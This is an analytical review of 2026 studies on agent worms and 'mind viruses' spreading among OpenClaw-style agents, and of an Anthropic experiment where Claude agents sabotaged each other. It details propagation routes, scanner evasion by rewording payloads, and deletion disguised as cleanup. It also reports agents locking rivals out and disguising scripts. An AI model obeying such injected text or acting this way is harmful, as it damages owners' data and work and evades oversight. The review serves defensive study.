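An infected agent can spread the worm to another agent in three ways. It can share a link to the attacker's web page, which contains start-up instructions for the other agent to copy. It can recommend a skill on ClawHub whose set-up instructions tell the agent that installs it to add the worm's text to AGENTS.md. Or it can copy the worm's text from its own AGENTS.md into the chat and ask the other agents to adopt it.

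The direct request requires a model to reproduce the worm at every step, and models tend to paraphrase. The infected agent therefore asks the recipient to paste back the edited file, compares it word for word with the original and sends corrections.

A web page or a skill delivers the same text to every victim, however many agents have passed on the recommendation. But if ClawHub deletes the skill or a hosting company takes down the page, no infected agent can use it to spread the worm. Defenders can't remove the direct request in one place, because each infected agent holds its own copy.

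### The trials and their results

Zhang and colleagues ran each combination of route, payload and model 50 times. Four of the five models were among the ten most used with OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, and the fifth was NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super. The researchers infected the first agent and set up the web pages and skills, and the agents then acted without human help. The infected agent had up to three attempts per trial, each with up to eight turns of conversation.

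A trial counted as a success only if the worm completed all three phases. The researchers checked the victim's AGENTS.md for keywords from the payload, restarted the agent and looked for a file that the payload would leave behind. They then sent a harmless message in a new chat to see whether the agent's reply contained the worm.

| Model | Link | Skill | Direct request | All routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
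| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| Average | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Infected skills were the most effective attack on every model except Minimax. GLM-5 resisted most links and direct requests, but 90% of the skill attacks on it succeeded. A plausible reason is that set-up instructions normally involve changes to an agent's files, so a request for such changes looks less odd there than in a chat message from a stranger.

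The experimental setup also favored the skill route. Zhang and colleagues list "pre-installed skill packages" among the parts of the experiment they scripted. The 82% figure therefore leaves out ClawHub's scanner, which might have blocked the skill, and probably some of the work of finding and installing it.

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hostile emails, files and web pages could get agents to change their own persistent files or install a harmful skill. The skill attack had the lowest success rate in almost every system tested, because the agent had to find the package, sometimes download it, and put it in the right folder. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 mini stopped every supply-chain attack. So the claim in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper that skill supply chains are universally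 vulnerable holds at most for agents that already have the skill.

Zhang and colleagues also claim "strict payload independence", meaning that success depends on the route and not on what the payload does, but their results contradict this. The reconnaissance payload succeeded in 69% of trials, the resource payload in 62% and the remote-control payload in 57%. Each payload had 750 trials, so the gap of 12 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

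Success rates differed far more between payloads when each model was considered separately. When the request came directly, the reconnaissance payload succeeded against GLM-5 in 62% of trials and the remote-control payload in only 16%. When the attack used links, the remote-control payload succeeded much more often than the resource payload against Minimax (90% against 42%) but much less often against DeepSeek (60% against 88%). An attacker who knew the victim's model could succeed much more often by choosing the right payload.

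### Repeated attempts, restarts and chains

Giving the worm more than one attempt raised its success rate against every model.

| Model | First attempt | Up to three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

Extra attempts alone would raise the success rate, so the results don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that repeated requests make a model less likely to refuse. If three attempts on GLM-5 had been independent and each had succeeded as often as the first, at most 14% of agents would have had no worm in their files, but 36% had none. An agent that refused once was therefore more likely than average to refuse again, perhaps because GLM-5 consistently refuses certain kinds of request.

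The researchers restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and no agent removed the worm from AGENTS.md. On average, the payload ran again after 78% of restarts when the infection came from a direct request, 82% when it came from a link and 90% when it came from a skill. Because the worm stays in the file, an agent that ignores the payload after one restart may still run it after the next.

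Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the worm could travel without help. They started 90 chains and capped each at five hops. The worm travelled 4.8 hops on average through skills, 4.1 through links and 3.0 through direct requests. With direct requests, the wording grew vaguer as it passed from model to model, and an order from a coordinator could turn into a suggestion from a peer.

Direct requests succeeded 74% of the time per hop. If that rate had been the same at every hop, chains would have averaged 2.2 hops. The observed average was longer, which suggests that early hops succeeded more often than later ones and fits the fading-text explanation. The 74% rate is therefore not a reliable basis for predicting longer chains.

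The restart and chain experiments both seem to have used Minimax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the most compliant of the five. The infection would probably stop spreading sooner in a chain of agents running Kimi.

### Infected agents that don't run the payload

Some agents, which Zhang and colleagues call asymptomatic carriers, spread the worm without running its payload. This is possible because the worm puts the payload and the group-chat rule in different parts of the file, so an agent can refuse the payload and still follow the rule.

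The effect is clearest in Kimi. The worm got into Kimi's AGENTS.md in 65% of trials, but the payload ran in only 48% because Kimi often blocked the suspicious command after the restart. Kimi passed the worm on in 55% of trials. All three phases succeeded in only 40%, so in about 15% of trials Kimi spread the worm even though another phase failed, most likely execution.

The size of this group is uncertain for the other models because the published rates are inconsistent. With Minimax, the payload ran in 89% of trials, the worm spread in 95%, and the full attack succeeded in 84%. These rates imply that every agent ran the payload, spread the worm, or did both, yet the researchers found the worm in only 96% of the files. The keyword search may have missed a few infections.

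An owner would have trouble noticing such an agent, because the payload doesn't run and nothing happens to the computer. The only sign is an odd message in a group chat that the owner may never read. If the next agent uses a less cautious model, the payload can run there.

### The epidemic model

Zhang and colleagues used a standard epidemiological model to estimate how far the worm might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. In each interaction cycle, every infected agent meets k others and infects each clean one with probability a, the attack success rate. Owners clean a share g of the infected agents per cycle, and a cleaned agent can be reinfected.

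While nearly all agents are clean, one infected agent becomes 1 + ka infected agents after one cycle. The researchers convert this growth, and the cleaning, into continuous rates:

growth = ln(1 + ka)

recovery = −ln(1 − g)

As the worm spreads, more of its attempts hit agents that already have it. If a share I of agents is infected, only a share 1 − I of the contacts can produce a new infection. New infections then arise at a rate of growth × I × (1 − I), while cleaning removes recovery × I. The two balance when

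I = 1 − recovery / growth

With five contacts per cycle and Kimi's success rate of 0.40, the growth rate is ln(3), or 1.099. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the recovery rate is 0.051 and the infected share of agents settles at about 95%. If they clean half, the recovery rate is 0.693 and the share settles at 37%.

| Success rate a | 5% cleaned per cycle | 50% cleaned per cycle |
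| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 93% | 0% |
| 0.40 (Kimi) | 95% | 37% |
| 0.63 (average) | 96% | 51% |
| 0.84 (Minimax) | 97% | 58% |

The worm dies out only if recovery is at least as fast as growth. Cleaning half the infected agents per cycle gives a recovery rate of ln(2), so 1 + 5a must be no more than 2, where a is the worm's success rate. The success rate must therefore be at most 0.20, half of what the worm achieved against the most resistant model. If only 5% of infected agents are cleaned per cycle, the limit falls to about 0.01.

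Reducing contact between agents also limits the worm's spread. With an average success rate of 0.63 and half the infected agents cleaned, the worm dies out if agents make one contact per cycle instead of five. With two contacts, infection settles at about 15%.

The formula is sound, but several of the inputs are guesses. Nobody has measured how many other agents a typical OpenClaw agent meets. The paper also doesn't give the length of a cycle. If an agent meets five others in an hour, owners would have to be unusually alert to clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, but if those meetings take a month, 5% would be slow.

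The model also assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts and can meet any other. Real agents would probably cluster in group chats, which would slow the worm because an infected agent soon runs out of uninfected agents to reach. A few agents that belong to hundreds of chats could speed it up by carrying it between clusters. The assumption that cleaned agents stay vulnerable is also pessimistic, since an owner who has found a worm might change the settings that let it in.

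The model underestimates the worm's spread in one respect. It uses the rate at which all three phases succeed, but an agent only needs to store and send the text to infect others. If half the agents are cleaned per cycle, using Kimi's propagation rate of 55% instead of its overall rate of 40% raises the infected share from 37% to 48%.

The paper estimates in one place that the worm would saturate a population of Minimax agents in about five cycles, and in another that it would take seven to eight. Starting from one infected agent and growing 5.2-fold per cycle, the worm would need more than six cycles to reach 40,000 agents even if it never encountered an already infected agent, so only the slower estimate fits the model.

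### What the testbed left out

The AgentWorm test used the real, unmodified OpenClaw software, which makes it more realistic than tests on home-made email assistants. But the agents all ran on one computer and exchanged messages through a simulated channel, so the claim that AgentWorm worked in a production-scale system is only partly true. No worm spread across a large network, and the figure of 40,000 agents appears only in the epidemic model.

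Real group chats are also busier, so other messages would compete with the worm's messages for the model's attention. A person might notice an agent asking everyone to edit their configuration files, and messaging apps may truncate or filter long messages. Zhang and colleagues accept that the worm would spread more slowly outside the laboratory.

The study's biggest gap is that it tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Other studies have tested these companies' models on OpenClaw, but only for the first two phases.

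Li and colleagues tested persistence with 150 cases in which outside content tried to plant something harmful in OpenClaw's persistent files or skills. These attempts succeeded in 65% of cases with GPT-5.4, 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 55% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another 150 cases, the harmful text was already in place, and the agent acted on it in 45%, 69% and 72% of cases, respectively.

These rates look similar to AgentWorm's, but Li and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked once on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. After they generated 1,500 candidates, only about 20% of the persistence attacks had passed this test. Attacks that weren't selected this way would therefore succeed much less often. The results still show that the better-known models share the weakness.

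In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw with a real Gmail account and a test account at the payment company Stripe. Requests to change the agent's identity files, including AGENTS.md, succeeded 65% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 and between 85% and 96% with Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The requests arrived over Telegram, which owners use to give their agents orders, so the agent had more reason to comply than it would with requests from a stranger's agent.

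Wang and colleagues also compared skills containing harmful written instructions with skills that came with a harmful program. Opus 4.6 carried out the harmful instructions in only 3% of trials and Sonnet 4.5 in 75%. Both ran the harmful program every time, because the agent doesn't normally read a program before running it. AgentWorm's skill route relies on written instructions, so a cautious model might well resist it. But a program could edit AGENTS.md without the model's approval.

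None of these experiments tested whether an infected GPT, Claude or Gemini agent would pass the worm on. Such an agent might not, since GPT-4o tended not to copy Chang and colleagues' email worm.

### Telling the agent to protect its files

The easiest defence is to add a warning to the agent's own instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested three levels of warning, taken from what OpenClaw users already write, on every model except Nemotron. The mildest advised general caution and told the agent to ask before acting when in doubt. The next added that web pages, emails and messages from others are data, not instructions. The strictest also forbade the agent from changing its own files in response to a chat message, a web page or a skill's set-up instructions.

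Without a warning, the worm succeeded in 65% of trials on these four models. The three warning levels reduced this to 55%, 53% and 37%. Even with the strictest warning, the skill route succeeded half the time. In the epidemic model, a 37% success rate would let the worm survive even if owners cleaned half the infected agents per cycle.

When the strictest warning failed, the model had usually read both the warning and the worm's text in the same file, treated them as equally authoritative, and followed the worm because its steps were more specific. The warning therefore works best before the worm first edits the file, when there is no competing text.

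Wang and colleagues got a stronger effect from a similar instruction, which told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. The instruction cut the share of harmful edits that succeeded from 87% to 5%. They counted only whether the agent made the edit, and they used different models and attacks, so the result doesn't show that their wording would stop AgentWorm.

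The instruction also blocked useful edits. Agents had accepted every legitimate request to remember something, such as a refund policy, but with the instruction they accepted at most 13%, depending on the model. They mostly stopped editing the files, whatever the request. An owner could still approve each change by hand, but much of the appeal of an assistant like OpenClaw is that it learns by itself.

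Protecting only some of the files might preserve more of this learning. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* proposes sealing high-authority files that rarely change and preventing loosely written summaries from becoming trusted long-term memories. An agent could still record a refund policy but could not rewrite its own rules.

### Sandboxes and shell restrictions

Ordinary software can enforce a limit regardless of what the model outputs. OpenClaw has two such controls. One limits the shell to a short list of permitted commands or turns it off. The other runs the agent's tools in a sandbox, so changes to files stay in a temporary copy of the system and are deleted when the session ends.

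| Phase | No control | Shell restricted | Sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persistence | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Execution | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Propagation | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| All three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting the shell brought the overall success rate to zero but hardly slowed the worm. OpenClaw edits files with a separate tool, so agents still wrote the worm into AGENTS.md and sent it to others. The restriction's main effect was that agents spread the worm without running the payload, so the overall rate alone overstates the protection.

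Even the zero for execution might not hold for a payload that used only the agent's web tool. Zhang and colleagues designed the remote-control payload to fetch its orders through that tool so that it would keep working with the shell turned off. In the defence tests, however, the payload used a shell command, so the restriction stopped it.

The sandbox stopped the worm in all three phases because the edit never reached the real AGENTS.md. The researchers regard this as guaranteed by the design and ran only a few trials to confirm it. They looked for the worm in a new chat, so the test doesn't rule out a sandboxed agent passing it on once, in the conversation where it first received it. They also didn't measure what the agent loses if it can't save useful changes to its own files.

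OpenClaw describes its sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary". Owners can also exempt individual tools from the sandbox or leave the agent's main session outside it, so the agent can still have access to the real files when the sandbox is turned on.

Li and colleagues' results also indicate how much the software around the model matters. With GPT-5.4, attempts to plant harmful text or skills succeeded 65% of the time on OpenClaw but only 9% on SeClaw, a similar assistant built for security. SeClaw also completed only 39% of users' ordinary tasks, compared with 76% for OpenClaw, so some of its safety may come from doing less.

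### Settings in public files

If a sandbox stops the worm, the danger depends on how many owners use one. *The trust boundary*, part of OpenClaw's documentation, states that sandboxing is off by default and that commands run on the host computer without asking. It describes the default set-up as a personal assistant for one trusted operator, which is very different from an agent in a group chat with strangers' agents.

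In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected every OpenClaw settings file they could find on GitHub. Of the 82 they could read, three restricted the shell and none turned on the sandbox. Fifty of the 82 came from real use (36 backups and 14 active installations), and none of those 50 restricted the shell.

In 29 of the 36 backup files, the owner required a login to reach the agent. But a login doesn't stop AgentWorm, because the worm arrives in a chat that the agent has already joined.

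The finding that nobody used the sandbox is uncertain. Even in a random sample of 50, a count of zero would be compatible with a true share of up to about 7%, and owners who publish their settings may not be typical. The count may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues say they looked for the sandbox switch among the tool settings, but OpenClaw's documentation for a version from June 2026 lists it among the agent settings. If the switch was already there in April, the survey could have missed owners who had turned it on.

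The researchers also examined 393 ready-made SOUL.md files that users share. Fewer than half contained any security advice, and most of that advice concerned privacy. The paper says in one place that fewer than five of the files forbade the agent to change its own configuration at another's request, and in another place that none did.

Convenience seems to be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues found 14 complaints about OpenClaw's system for approving commands. One owner spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and went back to an older version. Another discovered that permanently approving one harmless command also approved the entire shell. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that OpenClaw turn on the sandbox by default.

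### The move to Hermes Agent

Zhang and colleagues adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, an assistant from Nous Research, to test whether the weakness was specific to OpenClaw. Hermes uses similar configuration files and can install skills from ClawHub, but it has two extra barriers. A scanner with more than 65 rules checks each skill before installation. Hermes also loads only a short description of each skill at the start, and loads the full text only if the model opens the skill during a conversation.

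The scanner blocked the original payloads every time. The researchers then reworded them to do much the same thing without matching any of its rules, and all three passed. The instruction to spread the worm also passed, because it was plain English and contained no suspicious command.

The adapted worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. The execution rate fell the most, from 94% to 67%, because the payload could run only if the conversation gave the agent a reason to open the skill.

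The worm needed new payloads and a new trigger for Hermes, so it couldn't have spread there from OpenClaw by itself. Zhang and colleagues also tested only the skill route on Hermes. They left out links because Hermes blocks addresses on a private network, where their test pages were hosted. A real attacker would put the page on the public internet, so an attack through links might still work.

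## Agents that persuade others to adopt and spread a goal

AgentWorm spreads by getting agents to copy exact steps into a file. An attacker could instead try to change an agent's goal and let the agent find its own ways to spread the new one. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent could persuade others to adopt and spread a goal. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on.

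Unlike the self-replicating prompt that Lee and Tiwari tested, a mind virus can spread through open conversation, so other agents can ask questions, reword the idea or reject it.

### A planted agent in a coding team

The first experiment used a team of six agents, one of which was planted. The other five took jobs from a shared list, wrote and ran code in a shared sandbox, and could message each other privately. Each also had a memory file, MEMORY.md, where it could save information for after the session. The planted agent had instructions to hold a certain belief and spread it. Its only tool was messaging, so any action in the sandbox came from agents that had started out benign. Each agent ran for 30 turns.

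The planted agent could message all five teammates in the fully connected topology but only one in the other, and that teammate could then message the rest.

The researchers tried two goals they considered benign, whale welfare and AI welfare. They also tried two harmful ones, the supremacy of AI over humans and the supremacy of one country (China, the United States or Germany).

It's hard to guess which wording will persuade a model, so the researchers automated the search. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the first versions of the planted agent's instructions. The researchers ran each version four times and scored it by how strongly the other agents had adopted the idea. Kimi K2.5 then read the versions with their scores and rewrote them to score higher, usually for nine generations. A version that closely resembled a higher-scoring one lost points, which kept the search from settling on one wording.

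At the end of a session, the software warned the benign agents that it was about to wipe their context (everything in the model's input) and gave them one more turn to save what was important to them in a memory file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored each file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as an infection. The researchers had also tried judging the agents' messages, but some agents went along with the idea in conversation without adopting it. Some models reacted with surprise when asked about their views afterwards.

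### Which goals spread

In the fully connected team, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the goal of AI supremacy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. The goal of AI welfare spread to all of them except DeepSeek, which never wrote the idea in its memory file. The researchers think DeepSeek failed to use the file properly, so it probably wasn't resisting the goal.

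Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be less susceptible to harmful goals. But they developed the harmful versions only on Gemini 3 Flash, so the planted agent used arguments selected to work on Gemini. The evidence for Haiku's resistance is stronger, because a search aimed at Haiku failed every time. They ran no such search against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6 in the coding team. The researchers work at Anthropic or belong to its fellowship programme, and Anthropic made some of the models that did well.

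Far fewer agents adopted a goal when the planted agent could reach only one teammate. That teammate usually failed to convert the others. The researchers had developed the messages in the fully connected team, where the planted agent could do most of the persuading itself, so their search did little to favour messages that made converted agents good at persuading others.

### What the converted agents did

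In one trial with Haiku 4.5, the planted agent asked its teammates about their work, steered the conversation towards whales and then proposed a project to map whale sounds. Initially benign agents passed the project on, wrote code to translate whale calls and planned to contact marine biologists, but they had no email to do so. The goal was harmless, but an owner who wanted the original coding job done would have paid for the whale project instead.

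The harmful goals had worse effects. In an AI supremacy trial with Gemini 3 Flash, agents stopped their assigned tasks and wrote manifestos. They also wrote a script to copy the text into other files in the folder, and added lines to a file that the shell runs whenever it opens, so that the message would reappear. One agent also sent a network command to the cloud provider's internal address, which gives a machine information about itself.

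The network command occurred in 1 of 20 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be well below 1% or as high as about 25%. Attempts to make the goal persist or spread through files were much more common. Truly harmful actions were rare, and none caused harm outside the sandbox.

Agents also often made plans against teammates that hadn't adopted the goal. In a trial with the goal of Chinese supremacy, one agent called a teammate's silence "non-compliance" and proposed isolating it. In an AI supremacy trial, an agent declared a teammate hostile and asked another to help lock down the code. Some of these plans were made by two agents that had both started out benign. The researchers counted the trials in which agents discussed such plans, so the results don't show how often an agent lost access to anything.

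### A chain of agents that forget

The coding team could talk throughout the session, which let the planted agent keep repeating its case. To test whether a goal could spread without continuous contact, the researchers built a chain of short meetings. Two agents with separate sandboxes could exchange messages for ten turns each. The software then wiped their contexts, leaving only their files. If the new agent was infected, it later resumed, read its files and met another agent.

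Like OpenClaw assistants, these agents each had a SOUL.md file among their standing instructions. The researchers put the mind virus in the first agent's SOUL.md and gave the others OpenClaw's default version.

Following every meeting would soon have become impractical, so the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each step and divided them among the agents infected in the previous step. If each meeting infects a new agent with probability p, the infection grows when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, or more than two at p = 0.5.

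Most of the coding team's goals spread poorly here. AI supremacy and German supremacy did not get past the first meeting, and whale welfare lasted only a few hops. The other three travelled ten hops, but the agents at the end of the chain showed little sign of the original belief.

The researchers therefore repeated the search on short chains and rewarded versions that kept the belief intact. Some lasted over many hops, but others still changed as each agent retold the idea in its own words and mixed it with the default SOUL.md. American supremacy turned into a note about the agents' dependence on Linux and a type of processor. AI supremacy became a plan to wait until humans set some goals. The infection rate didn't fall as the belief faded, so an attacker could end up with a mind virus that spreads well but no longer serves its purpose.

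One solution the search found was to have agents copy part of the text word for word. A mind virus that does this is also a self-replicating prompt.

### Harmful actions presented as chores

The researchers also built mind viruses that spread an action instead of a belief. They tested four actions: creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, secretly changing how the computer saves code, deleting a user's files, and running an installation script from an unknown source.

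All four spread among both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents, although Haiku had rejected every harmful ideology. The text that spread the deletions presented them as tidying a shared computer after its previous user. In one recorded meeting, a Haiku agent accepted this explanation and deleted research notes, project files and login keys. It then added the instructions to its own SOUL.md, which already contained OpenClaw's default instruction to treat a person's data with respect. An agent that rejects an openly hostile goal may therefore still do serious damage if the damage is presented as routine cleanup. Haiku did resist one other action, stealing secrets, in every version the researchers tried.

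GPT-5.4 had also rejected AI supremacy, but it was about as susceptible to the action viruses as Haiku was. Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the text in its own SOUL.md, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its SOUL.md was empty.

Where an infected agent stored the text made a large difference, as the table shows. Of the agents infected after the first, 88% stored it in SOUL.md and 12% in another file.

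| Spreading agent | Infected the new agent | Failed because of the spreader | Failed because of the new agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First agent, infected by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, text in SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, text in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that kept the text in another file failed to spread it mostly because they overlooked or ignored the instruction to do so. Excluding those failures, they infected 55% of the agents they met, while agents that kept the text in SOUL.md infected 71%. An owner who stops an agent from editing SOUL.md would therefore slow the spread mainly by making infected agents less likely to try to infect others.

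These rates are for the best versions found in a long search, and most attempts would do worse. But a determined attacker would also search for the best version.

Giving the agents tasks protected them somewhat, mostly because infected agents focused on their tasks and didn't pass the text on. Agents were also less trusting when the researchers described the meetings as part of a social network. A strong personality did little to protect them. For example, an agent with a pirate persona spoke in pirate slang but still agreed to everything.

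In longer chains of 20 hops, the text sometimes changed in ways that helped it spread. The researchers tested altered versions of the cryptocurrency advertisement and the installation text from the end of the chain in 50 new meetings each, and some infected more agents than the originals. Successful changes included crediting the text to a named agent and softening its commands. The agents made these changes without anyone designing them, and the versions that spread better had more chances to continue.

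### The effect of a short warning

The most effective defence was a short paragraph at the end of the default SOUL.md. It warned the agent about self-spreading ideas and told it to refuse any request to both do something and pass the request on. None of the four action viruses spread among agents with this warning.

The researchers then searched for versions that could get around it, using Haiku 4.5. After 15 generations and more than 150 versions, none had spread beyond one hop. One version with much subtler wording infected the first new agent about 5% of the time. Warned agents often persuaded the infected agent to remove the text from its own SOUL.md.

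Even the strictest warning tested against AgentWorm was much less effective than the warning against mind viruses. The two studies used different models and attacks, which may explain much of the difference. But the AgentWorm warning was about changes to the agent's own files, while the mind virus warning described the request to pass something on, which all the successful mind viruses depended on.

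The researchers tested the warning only in the chain and only against action viruses. A planted agent that can argue with its teammates for 30 turns might be more successful against it, and the researchers acknowledge that a jailbreak might get an agent to ignore the warning.

The warning might also block useful messages. For example, an orchestrator might tell an agent to switch to a new test server and let the others know, which is also a request to do something and pass it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues don't report testing how often warned agents refuse such requests.

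### Real adoption or role-play

A memory file is only indirect evidence that an agent has adopted a goal. The researchers chose it partly because an agent uses it as a private notepad, so it is more likely than a message to reflect what the agent is trying to do. But the benign agents had instructions to record "ideas from teammates", so an agent could write about a teammate's belief just because its owner had asked for notes.

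The scoring rules reduce this problem for whale welfare because an agent got the top score only if it went beyond what it had heard. They work less well for AI welfare, where proposing a specific protection for AI systems could earn a 3. The planted agent had instructions to ask its teammates to name such a protection, so a teammate that answered and saved its answer could count as infected without having changed its goals. The published extract from GPT-5.4's memory file reads more like notes from a debate than a commitment.

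The test in the chain is somewhat better, because the researchers questioned agents after the wipe. When they asked one agent for advice on shutting down some outdated AI agents, it declined because of what was written in its files about the worth of other minds. But every agent also had instructions from the software to "embody" the persona in SOUL.md, so once the new belief was in that file, an agent that acted as if it held that belief was following its instructions.

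The agents' style also suggests role-play. Across different goals, the mind viruses and the agents they infected used similar language about resonance, consciousness and networks of nodes. The researchers mostly attribute this language to the model that wrote the texts. When they asked Kimi for new mind viruses without selection, 86% contained science-fiction language about nodes, compared with 79% of the versions that had survived the search. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind Viruses' That Spread Between Agents* (2026) instead took the similarity to mean that such themes may be inherently easier to transmit.

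The themes may still help a little, since harmful goals usually spread less well after the researchers removed the themes. In another test, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity in two models that distinguished texts with these themes from plain ones. Strengthening the pattern made the models message other agents more often, even when the models had only been given a hobby to care about. The researchers caution that the themed texts may also have more strongly urged agents to spread the goal, which could produce the same result.

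Whether an agent believes in the goal or is only playing a part makes little practical difference to its owner. The Haiku agent that deleted research notes did the same damage either way. The distinction matters more for predicting what an agent will do next, because an agent playing a part might abandon the goal when the conversation changes.

### Persuasion, malware and phishing

The planted agent in the coding team stated its goal openly and asked the others to join. It sent no infected files, harmful code or phishing messages in the usual sense.

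It can still reasonably be called an active malicious agent. The converted agents behaved differently because of what they read, so they count as infected under the test used for relays. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* lists social engineering between agents as a security threat, alongside rogue swarms. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent as defined by a small set of text files. If so, persuading the agent to rewrite one of them, SOUL.md, is much like altering a program.

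The main objection to treating persuasion as a sign of attack is that agents have to persuade each other in order to work together. A reviewer that convinces a coder to fix a bug, and to tell the tester about it, has also changed another agent's goal and got it to spread the change. A planted agent is malicious because it tries to turn the team away from the work of the team's owner without the owner's permission. A scanner that looked only for persuasive messages would flag the reviewer too.

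Persuasion and malware can also work together. The researchers built a private imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and searched for posts that would spread a mind virus. No version reached a second agent by persuasion alone, because infected agents reposted it in a weaker form. They then had the post persuade agents to run an installation script that overwrote SOUL.md. The script did the copying, so the post had to persuade each agent only once. Over one hop, this worked about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash, about 5% on GPT-5.4, and never on Haiku.

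### A real but limited risk

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are "a real but currently limited risk". The viruses are expensive to develop and often fail on another model or in another setting. Many attackers also wouldn't need one. If several agents share a computer, taking over one agent may give the attacker control of the machine, and on an open social network, flooding the site with posts may be easier than spreading a mind virus.

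The researchers also searched posts collected from the real Moltbook up to March 2026. They found about 2,000 posts that seemed designed to spread themselves, but no clear case of one passing through several agents. In most cases, a few accounts wrote nearly all the posts, and activity ended soon after those accounts stopped posting.

A mind virus would be more useful against a company whose most powerful agent takes messages only from other agents. For example, an attacker who can reach only the customer-service agent might need it to convert an agent in accounts, which could then convert the agent that makes payments. Once many agents were infected, the company might have to reset most of them at the same time, because any it missed could reinfect the others.

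The experiments may not predict well how such an attack would go. The agents started with almost empty workspaces, and in the chain they had little to do except talk to the agent they were connected to. Agents in a real company would have more work to distract them and probably fewer long conversations. But they would also run much longer than the test sessions did, giving an infected agent more chances to spread its goal.

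## Agents that wrote malware against each other without an attacker

In August 2026, in the same post as its test of lying sources, Anthropic described an experiment in which agents attacked each other even though nobody had told them to harm anything and no hostile text had reached them. The agents had ordinary programming jobs that couldn't all succeed.

### Three agents and one backend

The job was to migrate a backend, the part of a website or app that runs on a server, from Python to another programming language. This means rewriting the program and then switching the live service to the new version.

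Anthropic ran three instances of the same Claude model in Claude Code, its coding agent. Each instance had its own virtual machine, and a fourth ran the backend. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, each agent had a different target language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). At the start, no agent knew that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model.

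A company could create this situation by accident. Suppose three managers at the online shop each ask an agent to modernise the server, and none of them tells the others which language they chose. Each request is reasonable, but only one version can be live in the end.

### How the conflict escalated

The first damage was probably not malicious. If the Rust agent deployed its version and the Go agent then did the same, the Rust agent would find its work gone. It could interpret this as a fault, a colleague's mistake or sabotage. All the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that somebody was blocking them on purpose, and after they retaliated, the agents really were blocking each other on purpose.

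The agents disabled each other's user accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for rival programs and stopped them. They also planted harmful code disguised as another agent's code. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust backend identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent looked for a harmless-sounding name for its script, so that the other agents would find it harder to stop.

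Anthropic describes the agents' tools as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". "Malware" is a fair term for hidden programs written to stop other agents from working. "Self-replicating" is harder to assess, because none of Anthropic's examples is a program that copies itself to other machines, as a worm does. A script that runs in a loop can be very disruptive without copying itself.

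These attacks worked through the operating system of a shared machine, whereas AgentWorm worked through what the other models read. A model that resists injected instructions well can still attack other agents this way. In coding tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, an automated attacker's hidden instructions worked on the model in only 0.45% of attempts. But in the migration experiment, Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, often locked their rivals out.

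### Force, passivity and truce

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, for instance by removing their administrator rights or blocking their logins. It ended in passivity if all but one agent gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a solution. The remaining runs never settled.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The newer Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were also quicker, settling most runs within two hours.

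A truce rate of 98% is compatible with Anthropic's finding that the Mythos models often locked their rivals out, because the categories describe only how a run ended. In some runs, one Mythos agent won by force, the lockout was then reversed, and all three agents agreed on a truce. Anthropic counted these runs as truces.

The 98% therefore doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 attacked. Anthropic saw sabotage consistently in every model it tested, so the share of Mythos 5 runs with at least one attack must be far higher than 2%. An attack matters to an agent's owner even if a truce follows. If the shop's payment agent loses its account for an hour on a busy day, the shop loses sales even if the other agent later apologises.

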